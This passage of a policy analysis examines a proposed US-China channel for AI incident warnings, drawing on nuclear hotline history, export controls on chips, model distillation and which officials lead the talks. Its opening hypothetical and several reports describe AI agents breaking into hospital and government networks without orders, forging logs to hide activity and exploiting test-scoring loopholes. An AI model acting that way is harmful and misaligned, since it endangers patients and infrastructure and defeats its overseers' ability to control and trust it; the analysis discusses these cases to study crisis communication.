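Suppose that on the same dates the agents had broken into the network of a large hospital in Chengdu and made its patient records unavailable. A foreign target is plausible, because VOA reports that Australia has said an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals.

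The hospital would have to report within hours, so Chinese officials would know about the attack by 11 or 12 July. OpenAI would not know that its agents were involved until 20 July, so for more than a week Washington would have nothing to send, even over a good hotline. Meanwhile, Chinese investigators would be studying an operation in which hundreds of intruders had worked together and forged logs to hide their activity. If they traced it to servers in the United States, they could easily suspect an American intelligence agency.

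Once OpenAI understood what had happened, the message could still be delayed inside the United States. Federal law would not specifically require the company to tell anyone. If a patient had died, the case would probably count as a loss of control under California law, and OpenAI would have until 4 August to report it, or 24 hours if lives were still in danger. If nobody had been hurt, its lawyers could argue that the agents had not deceived OpenAI in the legal sense, so the company did not have to report the incident.

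OpenAI might well call the White House anyway. Officials would then have to find people who could interpret the agents' logs. They would also have to decide whether a hospital failure in which nobody died was a national security event, choose a department to contact Beijing, and find out whom to contact there.

If the message went out on 25 July, a Chinese official would read that an American company's software had attacked a hospital without orders, apparently while trying to work out how a test was scored. The explanation would be true, but after two weeks of silence it would sound like an excuse. Chinese officials would also remember earlier disputes, such as the Ministry of State Security's accusation in October 2025 that the US National Security Agency had hacked the centre that keeps China's standard time. Xiao warns that governments with little time and information may mistake a technical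 failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate.

Washington could make the same mistake. In November Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese AI models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. American officials who shared his view might not believe that a Chinese agent had entered a Texas water system by accident. Chinese agents can also get past their limits. Mint reports that, according to the American firm Frontier Security, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a closed test environment.

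In a case like the hospital's, the victim's government would know about the attack before the developer's government knew about the agents, so the most useful first message might be a question. If Beijing could have asked on 12 July whether an American company was running agents that had contacted the hospital's network, Washington could have put the question to the few frontier developers, and OpenAI might have found the answer in a day or two. Bessent has described the channel as a way to send warnings. For it to handle questions as well, each government would need a way to make its companies search their records and answer quickly.

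### What earlier channels did in use

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev took hours to arrive. The following June their governments agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. It carried written messages, which left less room for misunderstanding than telephone calls through interpreters. Operators tested it around the clock.

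The line proved useful in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the line to tell Moscow why, so that Soviet leaders would not think the United States was entering the war. An AI channel would serve a similar purpose. But Johnson knew what the flights were for because he had ordered them, whereas American officials might at first know less than the victim about a break-in by a company's AI agents.

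A 1971 US-Soviet agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war required each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident involving a possible nuclear detonation, if the incident could create such a risk. Either side could also ask for information about an unexplained nuclear incident. Both provisions would suit AI, because neither government would have to wait until it knew the cause. There is little public evidence of how the accident clause worked in practice, but in October 1986 Moscow sent the kind of message the agreement called for. The day after a Soviet missile submarine caught fire near Bermuda, it told Washington that there was no danger of a nuclear explosion.

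After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days. By then, workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a government to promptly tell countries that may be affected what happened, when and where, and to name a contact who can be reached at any hour. China and the United States are both parties.

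The convention applies only if a radioactive release may cross a border and affect safety in another country, and the government of the country where the accident happened is usually the first to judge whether it meets that condition. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. Researchers traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that an accident had happened there, and no government admitted responsibility. A similar rule for AI could fail in the same way if a government did not want to admit that a company under its jurisdiction had lost control of a model.

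The United States and China have had trouble reaching each other in a crisis. On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. American officials telephoned their Chinese counterparts but could not reach them for hours. The two presidents had had a direct line since 1998, but the defence ministries did not agree to set one up until 2008. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing refused the call and later said Washington had not created the right atmosphere for one.

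The refusal in 2023 was a political choice, so a better phone line would not have helped. The silence in 2001 is harder to explain, but one plausible reason is that Chinese officers did not want to speak before their leaders had settled on a position.

### Objections to the channel

If the agents had entered the hospital through an unknown flaw in widely used software, a detailed warning might reveal that flaw to Chinese intelligence before American users had fixed it. Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how the governments protected sensitive information. They could limit the first message to the time of the incident, the systems affected, what the agents did and whether they had stopped, and withhold the technical cause until a fix was ready. This works fairly well when the recipient is the victim and already knows about the damage.

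An incident channel would work less well for near misses. Huxiu relays a CNN report that American special operations forces almost boarded a Chinese cargo ship because an AI chatbot had wrongly indicated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. A senior analyst stopped the operation at the last moment. China had an obvious interest in learning about the mistake, but the Pentagon would probably never send such a report voluntarily, because it would reveal something about how American forces gather and use intelligence.

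A government could also use the channel to deceive the other. It might attack a power grid with AI agents and report an accident, or ask innocent-looking questions to learn what the other side's investigators had noticed. But the recipient would not have to believe the message and could continue its own investigation. The sender would also have put a false account on record, which later evidence might contradict. A similar channel carried a disputed message in October 2016, when the Obama administration used a US-Russia link for cyber incidents to warn Russia against interfering in the presidential election. Russia denied interfering, so the message did not settle the facts, but it made the American position clear to Moscow.

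After 2001 and 2023, the most serious doubt is whether Beijing would answer when relations were worst, which is also when a misunderstanding would be most dangerous. Xiao suggests starting with emergency contact points between the relevant agencies, which could develop into a more formal system. Technical staff could exchange test messages every week to make contact routine. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or infrastructure of similar importance, should reach both countries' leaders quickly. A written warning might help even without a reply, because the recipient could act on it. But for a real exchange, leaders in both capitals would have to let the official on duty acknowledge a message and ask questions before the leaders had decided on a political response.

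## Whether the two governments want the same things

An incident channel would cost either government very little. Limits on what companies may build or release would cost more, and each government would need a reason to accept them. The reason most often given is that the two countries face the same dangers. Set out as premises, the argument is:

1. Some dangers of frontier AI would seriously harm both countries.
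2. Neither country can remove these dangers by acting alone.
3. Joint limits would cost each country less than the harm they prevent.
4. Both governments believe all of this.

If the premises are true, both governments should want an agreement, although each might be tempted to break it while the other complied. The argument has to work for each country separately, because neither government is likely to accept a loss for the world's benefit.

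### Which dangers the countries share

Criminals and terrorists with a powerful model threaten both countries in much the same way, because the two countries depend on the same software. Mythos found weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, according to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026). One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

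But the governments define misuse differently. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned that misuse of AI could endanger political security, ideological stability and critical infrastructure, the Bulgarian news site Vesti reported. A gang that shut down a power grid would alarm both governments, but the United States would not help China stop a dissident who used a model to write a banned pamphlet. The two governments also share an interest in keeping unknown software flaws from criminals, but not in repairing every flaw, because intelligence services in both countries exploit them.

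An AI agent that escapes its developer's control could do damage in either country, so both would gain from an early warning. Their interests would differ after an attack. The country that was harmed would want to know everything about the model and might demand compensation, while the country where the model was developed would want to protect its company's secrets. The July attack on Hugging Face involved American agents, so for now China might receive more warnings than it sent. That could change as more people run Chinese models, which anyone can download. If someone in Brazil used one to build an agent that attacked a bank in Ohio, Beijing could fairly say that it had no control over the agent.

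Neither government wants a war that starts by mistake. Bessent told his New York audience in November that the SI Dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", The Straits Times reported. But both militaries also want AI for a war they might choose to fight. In 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous drones and other systems, chiefly to offset the size of China's forces. A rule that a person must approve every target would weaken such a force, especially if the enemy jammed its radio links. American commanders might accept human control over nuclear weapons but resist it for individual drones in a war over Taiwan.

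The risk of losing control of a very powerful model would give the two countries their strongest common interest, if that risk is real. A system that nobody could shut down would endanger the country that built it as well as its rival. But no such catastrophe has happened, so people have to judge its likelihood from theory and smaller incidents, and they disagree widely. A government that puts the chance at one in ten has far more reason to accept limits than one that puts it at one in a million.

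The two countries' interests are directly opposed if one of them might gain a lead that the other could never close. If AI systems came to do most AI research, a country a few months ahead might improve its models faster and faster, and end up with lasting military and economic superiority. This is uncertain, since rivals can copy ideas and new chip factories take years to build. Still, Trump has spoken as though the contest could be decisive. "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win," he said in July, according to Asia Times. He has also said that Xi described the two countries as "fighting for it" (Guldogan, 2026, *Trump says he discussed AI safeguards with China’s Xi*).

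This conflict also affects efforts to reduce the shared dangers. A joint pause in training might lower the risk of losing control of AI, but it would preserve the advantage of whichever country was ahead when it began.

Countries can also do a good deal alone. For example, the United States could slow its developers a little while they are ahead and still keep the lead. Cooperation adds most when the danger starts in the other country, because the United States cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a dangerous model, and China cannot make an American company contain its AI agents.

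### What limits would cost

A government considering a limit has to compare its benefit with its cost. The benefit is the fall in the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage the disaster would do. The cost is lost economic output plus any ground lost to the rival. In symbols, a country gains from the limit if

Δp × H > C + R

where Δp is the fall in probability, H the harm, C the lost output and R the value of the lost ground.

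Suppose delaying new models by six months would lower a country's chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 2% to 1%. The delay would be worth $100 billion to that country. If it cost $60 billion in lost output, the country should accept it. If the country also expected to lose ground worth $50 billion to its rival, it should refuse, even though it feared the disaster as much as before. Since ground lost by one rival is roughly ground gained by the other, the same limit can be a good bargain for one country and a bad one for the other. Nobody can measure the real figures well. For a disaster that might end human life, the harm is so large that almost any fall in probability would justify a delay, which is why the dispute over likelihood matters so much.

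China could lose a lot by agreeing to limits on AI. State-led funds worth hundreds of billions back its AI industry, and the government wants AI in 90% of key industrial sectors by 2030, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). But some limits would barely affect that plan. Zhu Min, a former deputy governor of China's central bank, said in June that the country's advantage "was never about building the largest model", Asia Times reported. He thinks it comes from having more factories and more uses for AI. If he is right, capping only the very largest training runs would hurt China less than American companies, which have staked more on the frontier.

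Influential people in China reject even that kind of restraint. Gao Wen, who sits on the national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wanted regulation to make AI trustworthy without holding the technology back. Gao spoke as an adviser, so his remarks do not commit the government, but they agree with what its spokesmen have said.

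### What the leaders say they want

Trump has given different accounts of what he wants. On the flight home from Beijing on 15 May, he said he and Xi had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". Asked which ones, he mentioned only "the guardrails that we talk about all the time", Tech Times reported. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that in a call with Nvidia's Jensen Huang on 14 September, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and suggested that critics were playing into the hands of political opponents or China.

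Ten days later, hours before the talks with Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". The L.A. Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) quotes the rest of the post: "That is China's position also. Our guardrail is the DOJ!" He presumably meant that prosecutors at the Justice Department (DOJ) could punish people who misuse AI. Interfax-Ukraine reported that in his Shenzhen speech against "globalist regulation", he also said AI was almost entirely good but had some bad elements that needed careful handling. The next day he announced the "joint guardrails".

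These statements are consistent if Trump would accept narrow rules against criminals and accidents but oppose anything that slowed American companies. Or he may have no settled view. Chinese negotiators would have trouble telling which is true from his public remarks, and his officials are divided about regulation too.

Beijing's position has been steadier. When it announced the dialogue in May, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries should promote the development of AI and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi has since called for shared rules and technical standards, in Shanghai in July, and for human control, in Washington and Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting records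 Trump as also calling for cooperation, but it describes no specific safety mechanism.

China's government does not want development to slow. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Guo replied two days later that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the proposal part of a "silent AI Cold War". Chinese officials had some reason to suspect the proposal's purpose, because Amodei also wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten controls on exports to China, as NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* explains.

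Human control and rapid development can go together. A power company can let its engineers override the AI that runs its grid while the developer trains a more capable model every year. But rapid development becomes dangerous if methods of control don't improve as fast as the models do. An American official told the L.A. Times that Xi's remarks in Washington reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. This is an American's second-hand account of Chinese views, but Chinese regulators express a similar worry in their published safety framework.

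Trump was therefore largely right that China's position was also to leave AI where it is. The two governments believe enough of the argument to discuss the risks from criminals and accidents. Neither has said it would accept slower development, so the fourth premise fails for the most ambitious limits.

Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under Biden, thinks even the narrower discussion is hopeless. Citing the dialogue that began in Geneva, he said the Chinese had shown little interest in negotiating in good faith on shared risks, and that "their number-one priority is catching up to the United States in AI", according to Tech Times. Beijing might want talks in 2026 mainly as a way to obtain chips, so its eagerness for them does not refute him. Better evidence against him comes from November, when China promised closer cooperation on AI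 safety days after the United States tightened its chip controls, though that promise was easy to make.

### The American lead

Bessent said the American lead makes "wholesome discussions" with Beijing possible, according to Avcioglu (2026), *US can hold AI talks with China*. He also said the United States would set the course by its own best practices and values and then spread them to the world, according to Diena.lt's *Bessentas*. His reasoning has some force, because the country in the lead can propose the rules and can delay a model for safety tests without necessarily falling behind.

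But a leader that expects to win has little reason to limit itself. In June Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). An official who believes that would reject any safety measure that seriously narrowed the US lead. The country that is behind also has little reason to accept a limit that keeps it there. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, suspects the United States of using the talks to write rules that would put other countries at a permanent disadvantage.

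The two governments would prefer different limits on the size of training runs. Suppose the largest American run used 10²⁷ FLOP and the largest Chinese one 10²⁶. The United States would prefer that each country promise to stay at its present level, which would keep China at a tenth of the American scale. China would prefer a shared ceiling of 10²⁷, which would let Chinese companies catch up while American ones waited. Rules on testing a model or storing it securely are easier to discuss, partly because they do much less to change who is ahead.

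The size of the American lead depends on how one measures it. In January 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April Amodei expected Chinese models to match Mythos in roughly six to 12 months, or between October 2026 and April 2027, Tech Times reported. Both estimates suggest that the lead is substantial but short compared with the time governments usually need to negotiate arms limits.

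Popular votes and public benchmarks make the race look closer. The Fudan researchers, for example, reported a gap of 2.7%. These measures may understate the American lead when companies withhold their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos. They may also overstate the ability of models trained to do well on familiar tests.

The gap in computing power is much wider, at about five to one by the UN panel's figures, but it may not last either. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding 2026), an analysis for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites a forecast that the United States has only 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power. If the forecast is right, American negotiators have a reason to seek limits now, while they have more to offer, and Chinese negotiators have a reason to wait.

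### Chips

China's main complaint is about American controls on advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of Nvidia's best processors to China since October 2022. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, relaxed part of this policy for chips such as the H200, which is powerful but not Nvidia's newest. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that a licence would be refused with case-by-case review.

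The conditions in the Federal Register limit a company's shipments of such a chip to China and Macau to half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States. The Chinese buyer must also keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely. When reporters asked Bessent in May about news that Washington had cleared H200 sales to several Chinese companies, he said there had been "a lot of back and forth", according to Avcioglu.

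The rule of 16 November restricted the rental of chips in data centres abroad. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will give a company based in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed and the precision of its calculations. The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres and covers access through intermediaries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

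Twelve million units correspond to about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation reported in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the efficiency typical of large training runs, 750 chips would need roughly a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough chips for ordinary business, but not enough to train a frontier model quickly. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that report on their use. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

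BIS said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Bessent's department thus helped restrict China's access to computing power while he led the talks on AI safety. BIS expected the rule to take effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Beijing objected at once. Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion" and said it went against understandings between the two sides, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, Global Times reported in *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). China also had a way to retaliate. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium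 and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November, The Straits Times noted. American industry uses all three, and gallium and germanium go into semiconductors.

Xi nonetheless gave Trump an unusually warm welcome. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that China needed to stop a spiral of further controls and that Trump was Xi's "best option". Democrats in Congress want even stricter controls. Beijing therefore has a reason to continue the safety talks even if it expects little progress on safety, because they help preserve its relationship with Trump.

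Harding argues against trading chip controls for an AI agreement. He expects that more American chips would help China close the computing gap and strengthen its military, and he doubts that promises nobody can enforce or verify would restrain Beijing. If China later broke the agreement, it would keep the chips already delivered. The Brookings analysts who favour parallel action also want export controls off the agenda.

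The main argument for including chips is that China wants them more than anything else the United States could offer. Chen Xia expected talks without them to yield only "toothless risk management clauses". Renting China access to chips would solve part of the problem with delivering them, since an American supplier could cut off remote access if China broke an agreement. The November rule could permit this, because BIS will consider licences "on a case-by-case basis", according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). No official has publicly proposed renting, and Chinese companies might not want to depend on access that Washington could end suddenly.

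The two governments can exchange testing methods or incident warnings without settling their dispute over chips. They would have to discuss chips to agree on a ceiling for training, because the number of chips a company has determines how large a model it can train and how easily others can detect the training. China would also have to ask why it should accept a ceiling while the United States was separately restricting the computing power China needed to reach it.

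### Accusations of model copying

American officials have their own complaint. On 21 July, Bessent said the administration was finding evidence that Chinese companies had built their models on American ones, according to Asia Times. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, can transfer some abilities much more cheaply than developing them. It may not transfer the safeguards, so the copy could help a hacker the original would have refused.

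Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the L.A. Times before the September meeting that distillation was one of the issues blocking cooperation. Distillation weakens the American case for restraint, because a competitor may copy a model's abilities while the company that built it spends months making it safe. Chip controls make copying more attractive. According to Asia Times, companies such as DeepSeek turned to distillation as the restrictions tightened.

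The two governments could try to agree to ban the copying of AI models, but they would first have to decide what counts as copying. Opening thousands of false accounts to collect answers from a rival's model is an easy case. Training on web pages is harder to classify, because many of them contain text generated by other companies' models.

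## Which officials speak for the United States

When Chinese officials want to discuss chips, copied models or runaway agents, they need to know which American the president has chosen to answer them. That person's authority to speak comes from the president's choice, not automatically from running a department or from expertise in AI. In July 1971, for example, Richard Nixon sent his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, on a secret visit to Beijing to prepare the opening to China, and told his secretary of state little about it.

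A president can also undercut his own negotiator. On 29 September, four days after the White House announced the SI Dialogue, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Bessent kept preparing the dialogue, and by 20 November Trump was describing "joint guardrails". Karoline Leavitt, Trump's former press secretary, said his cabinet knows he is "the final decision-maker on all topics", including AI and trade, as quoted in The Daily Beast's *Leavitt Reveals What She’s Seen in Closed-Door MAGA Clashes*.

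### How the talks came to the Treasury

Bessent leads the AI talks because he was already leading the trade talks. He and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, had been negotiating with Vice Premier He Lifeng over tariffs and export restrictions. Bessent met He near Seoul days before Trump's May visit to Beijing, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. When the presidents agreed during that visit to start a dialogue on AI, Bessent and He already had a working channel.

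In July, Quartz relayed a Reuters report, based on five unnamed sources, that Bessent would lead the American delegation. In *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), a senior administration official later said the choice made sense because Bessent and Greer were "the point guys on China", without mentioning any knowledge of AI.

AI has stayed closely linked to trade in the talks ever since. In late July the two sides were still using the channel to discuss new boards for trade and investment. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) reported a complaint from a person familiar with the talks that China was creating new risks for American companies. The New York meetings in September covered rare earths as well as AI and trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua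 report, described the exchange on AI as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

The White House announced the SI Dialogue in a fact sheet that was mostly about other matters. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the summit's results included better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction and Chinese plans to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in both 2027 and 2028.

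### The case for and against Bessent

Bessent can reach the president quickly, and his Chinese counterpart knows him. Curi and Caputo's sources said that the private sector and critical infrastructure operators trust him, and that he helped calm relations between Anthropic and the administration after the company fell out with the Pentagon. A negotiator who wants AI companies to share information about their models needs their trust, especially while most of their cooperation is voluntary.

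The Treasury has also run broad talks with China before. In 2006 Henry Paulson, George W. Bush's treasury secretary, began a Strategic Economic Dialogue with Vice Premier Wu Yi, which came to cover energy and the environment as well as trade. And some AI risks, such as attacks on banks, fall within the Treasury's normal work.

Bessent's main handicap is a lack of people who know the technology. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the September talks, notes that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI, and predicts that coordinating the other agencies will stretch his small staff. The department has some experience from reviewing foreign investments for security risks and running the restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI. But this work requires officials to judge companies and deals, not whether a model could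 break into a power grid.

The connection with trade is harder to assess. A single negotiator can offer a concession on tariffs to get a better result on AI, or use the regular trade meetings to keep the AI talks alive. He could also give up something on safety to save a trade deal, particularly with the trade truce due to expire in January. Bessent and Greer have tried to limit this risk by discussing some subjects separately. Greer said after the New York meeting that export controls had not been on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, according to The Business Times. Separating the subjects only partly solves the problem, because China can still raise chips with the same people soon afterwards.

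Bessent has also said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race. That view may reassure Americans who fear he will concede too much, but it could make Chinese officials doubt that he wants any agreement that would restrain the United States.

### The other candidates

The secretary of state is the most obvious alternative. International law presumes that foreign ministers may negotiate for their countries, while other ministers may have to show written authority before they conclude a treaty. The State Department also has a bureau for arms control, deterrence and stability, whose work includes the risk that new technologies might turn a crisis into a war. Asia Society considers it the natural bureau to handle the arms control side of an AI dialogue. But it would be poorly suited to talks on how companies test and release commercial models, because much of the argument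 would be about business.

Marco Rubio is both secretary of state and national security adviser, so he could direct the diplomats and use the National Security Council (NSC), the White House staff that coordinates departments on security. One difficulty is that Beijing put sanctions on him in 2020, when he was a senator, but he and Bessent still sat on either side of Trump in Shenzhen, The Straits Times reported. The NSC can settle disputes between departments in the president's name, but Trump cut its staff sharply in 2025, and each new president rebuilds it.

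According to Asia Society, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has more expertise in evaluating frontier models than any other part of the government, and has arrangements to test those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. Any serious exchange of testing methods with China would need its staff.

CAISI has little political protection. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. Commerce then chose Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI would also be an awkward diplomatic partner because it assesses Chinese models, and Beijing may see those assessments as part of its competition with the United States. Asia Society says CAISI's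 officials have had little serious contact with Chinese safety researchers, even at international meetings both attended.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick led the discussions on AI at the G20 meeting in North Carolina in September, while Bessent led those with China, so Trump had divided the speaking role by forum.

**The National Cyber Director and the NSA.** Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, played a large part in drafting the June executive order on testing models. His office coordinates defence against hackers and would be useful in talks about AI-directed cyberattacks. It has less influence in Washington than the Treasury, and it lacks experience with dangers such as AI helping people make biological weapons.

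The National Security Agency (NSA) has stronger technical staff and more influence. It intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks, and its director also commands the military's cyber forces. Asia Society expects the NSA to insist on a major role in assessing models, but doubts that it belongs in the early rounds of talks with China. NSA officials would have good reason to say little in those meetings, and their Chinese counterparts, who have publicly accused the agency of hacking, could reasonably distrust what they did say.

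Since April 2024, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration and its laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top secret environment to see whether the models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. They have also worked with the company on software that detects dangerous nuclear questions. Asia Society describes the agency and its laboratories as the only parts of the government that had run classified evaluations of frontier models on a continuing basis.

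Neither country wants terrorists to get such help, so this would be a sensible subject for an early exchange. Secrecy makes it difficult, because the questions in a good test cover the knowledge that a bomb-maker lacks and could be useful to one. American scientists could more safely explain how they organise and score a test than hand over its contents.

**The White House science office.** Michael Kratsios directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which helped write the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. He has a broad view of AI policy and access to the White House, but Asia Society finds that he has focused on promoting the technology and put little effort into governing frontier models. His office also faces a legal obstacle that the other candidates do not.

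In 2011 Congress barred the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and NASA from using their funds to "participate, collaborate, or coordinate bilaterally in any way with China". Later spending laws repeated this restriction, known as the Wolf Amendment after Republican congressman Frank Wolf, but added an exception. Under the 2024 version, OSTP could work with China if it certified to Congress and the FBI, at least 30 days beforehand, that the activity carried no risk of giving China technology or data important to national or economic security. It also had to certify that it would not knowingly deal with officials whom the United States had found to be directly involved in human rights abuses. Because Congress sets the rule in yearly spending laws, what OSTP may do in December 2026 depends on the law that now funds it.

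The restriction almost immediately led to a dispute over who chooses American negotiators. President Barack Obama's science adviser, John Holdren, took part in meetings with Chinese officials in May 2011. The Justice Department advised that Congress could not use a spending law to stop the president from conducting diplomacy through the official he preferred. But the Government Accountability Office, which audits spending for Congress, concluded that the science office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on the meetings. Trump could probably rely on the Justice Department's argument to send Kratsios, but he can avoid the dispute by sending someone else.

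On 4 October Trump announced that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House task force on AI. According to Cybernews, he named three other leaders: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None of them works for the Treasury, State or Commerce departments. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, so it has the access that CAISI lacks.

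Clayton spent much of his career as a Wall Street lawyer and chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He has no background in the technology industry, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). In July, as Trump's choice for intelligence chief, he said the United States and China could still work together economically (Quaggin, *Trump intel pick to play ‘helpful’ role in agreeing economic strategy*, 2026). He has prioritized American leadership in AI, telling The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

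The force has 120 days to report on the risks and benefits of AI and on what the federal government should do. Counting from the announcement, the report would be due around 1 February 2027, well after the Miami summit. There is no known account of the force's work since early October, or any sign that it has a part in the talks with China. It could still affect the talks, because its charter includes a review of how the government learns about AI incidents, and any warning to Beijing would depend on the government learning about them.

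### Expertise without authority

Asia Society calls this arrangement an "expertise-authority gap". It identifies five functions a government needs to deal with frontier AI: testing models, judging their effect on national security, weighing the consequences for industry, coordinating diplomacy, and getting political approval. No American agency combines all five. The people who know most about models usually lack the authority to make decisions about them, while the senior officials who have that authority lack the staff to evaluate a model. Asia Society finds a similar gap in China.

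If He Lifeng proposed that the two countries exchange their methods for testing whether a model can attack a power grid, Bessent could agree during the talks. CAISI's staff would then have to describe their tests, but they work for Lutnick. The NSA would want to remove anything that revealed how Americans attack networks. The government's benchmark for advanced cyber abilities is also classified under the June order. The companies might object to revealing weaknesses that CAISI had found in their models. Bessent could not give orders to any of these groups, so if they could not agree on a text, the dispute would go to the White House.

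Asia Society argues that without agencies able to do this work, the leaders' approval produces "a channel rather than a process". This is persuasive for an exchange of testing methods, which requires testers, but it explains less about why the talks as a whole started slowly. Trump could reduce the gap in a day by ordering CAISI and the nuclear laboratories to lend staff to Bessent, and by naming someone to settle their disputes. If he does not, it may be because he cares more about staying ahead of China. Asia Society's analysis accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental.

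### The delegations in Geneva

The 2024 meeting in Geneva should show whether the gap matters in practice, but specialists disagree about who attended. MacCarthy and Schonander think American technical experts were mismatched with Chinese political officials, and they name Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department as leaders of the American team. Asia Society gives almost the opposite account of the American side, describing the channel as staffed by generalists from the diplomatic service and the NSC, with technical expertise "sorely lacking".

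The two accounts agree on who led the delegation. Chhabra was the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, and Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Chhabra trained as a lawyer and Center as a historian, though both had specialised in technology policy. They were experts compared with most diplomats, but neither job involved testing models. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about what "technical" means. The leaders' backgrounds fit Asia Society's description better, but the rest of the delegation could still have included engineers.

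The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's delegation. Geopolitechs adds that the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency and the internet regulator took part in a supporting role. The delegation was thus broader than MacCarthy and Schonander suggest, though diplomats led it.

Asia Society blames the channel's collapse after Trump took office on its staffing, arguing that institutions with technical capacity and authority over frontier models would have lasted better. This is hard to show from one case. The White House and State Department posts that ran the talks depended on the president, and the new administration had little interest in the dialogue. It could also have dropped a delegation of skilled engineers. Better staffing would probably have improved the Geneva talks but not led to another round.

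In 2026 the delegations have had the opposite weakness. Bessent and He are senior enough to make decisions, but both came to AI through economics. Reuters' sources said in July that China wanted technical rather than political talks. After the New York meeting, Li Chenggang, China's top trade negotiator, said a working group would continue the next day. Public reports do not say whether that group included anyone who had tested an AI model.

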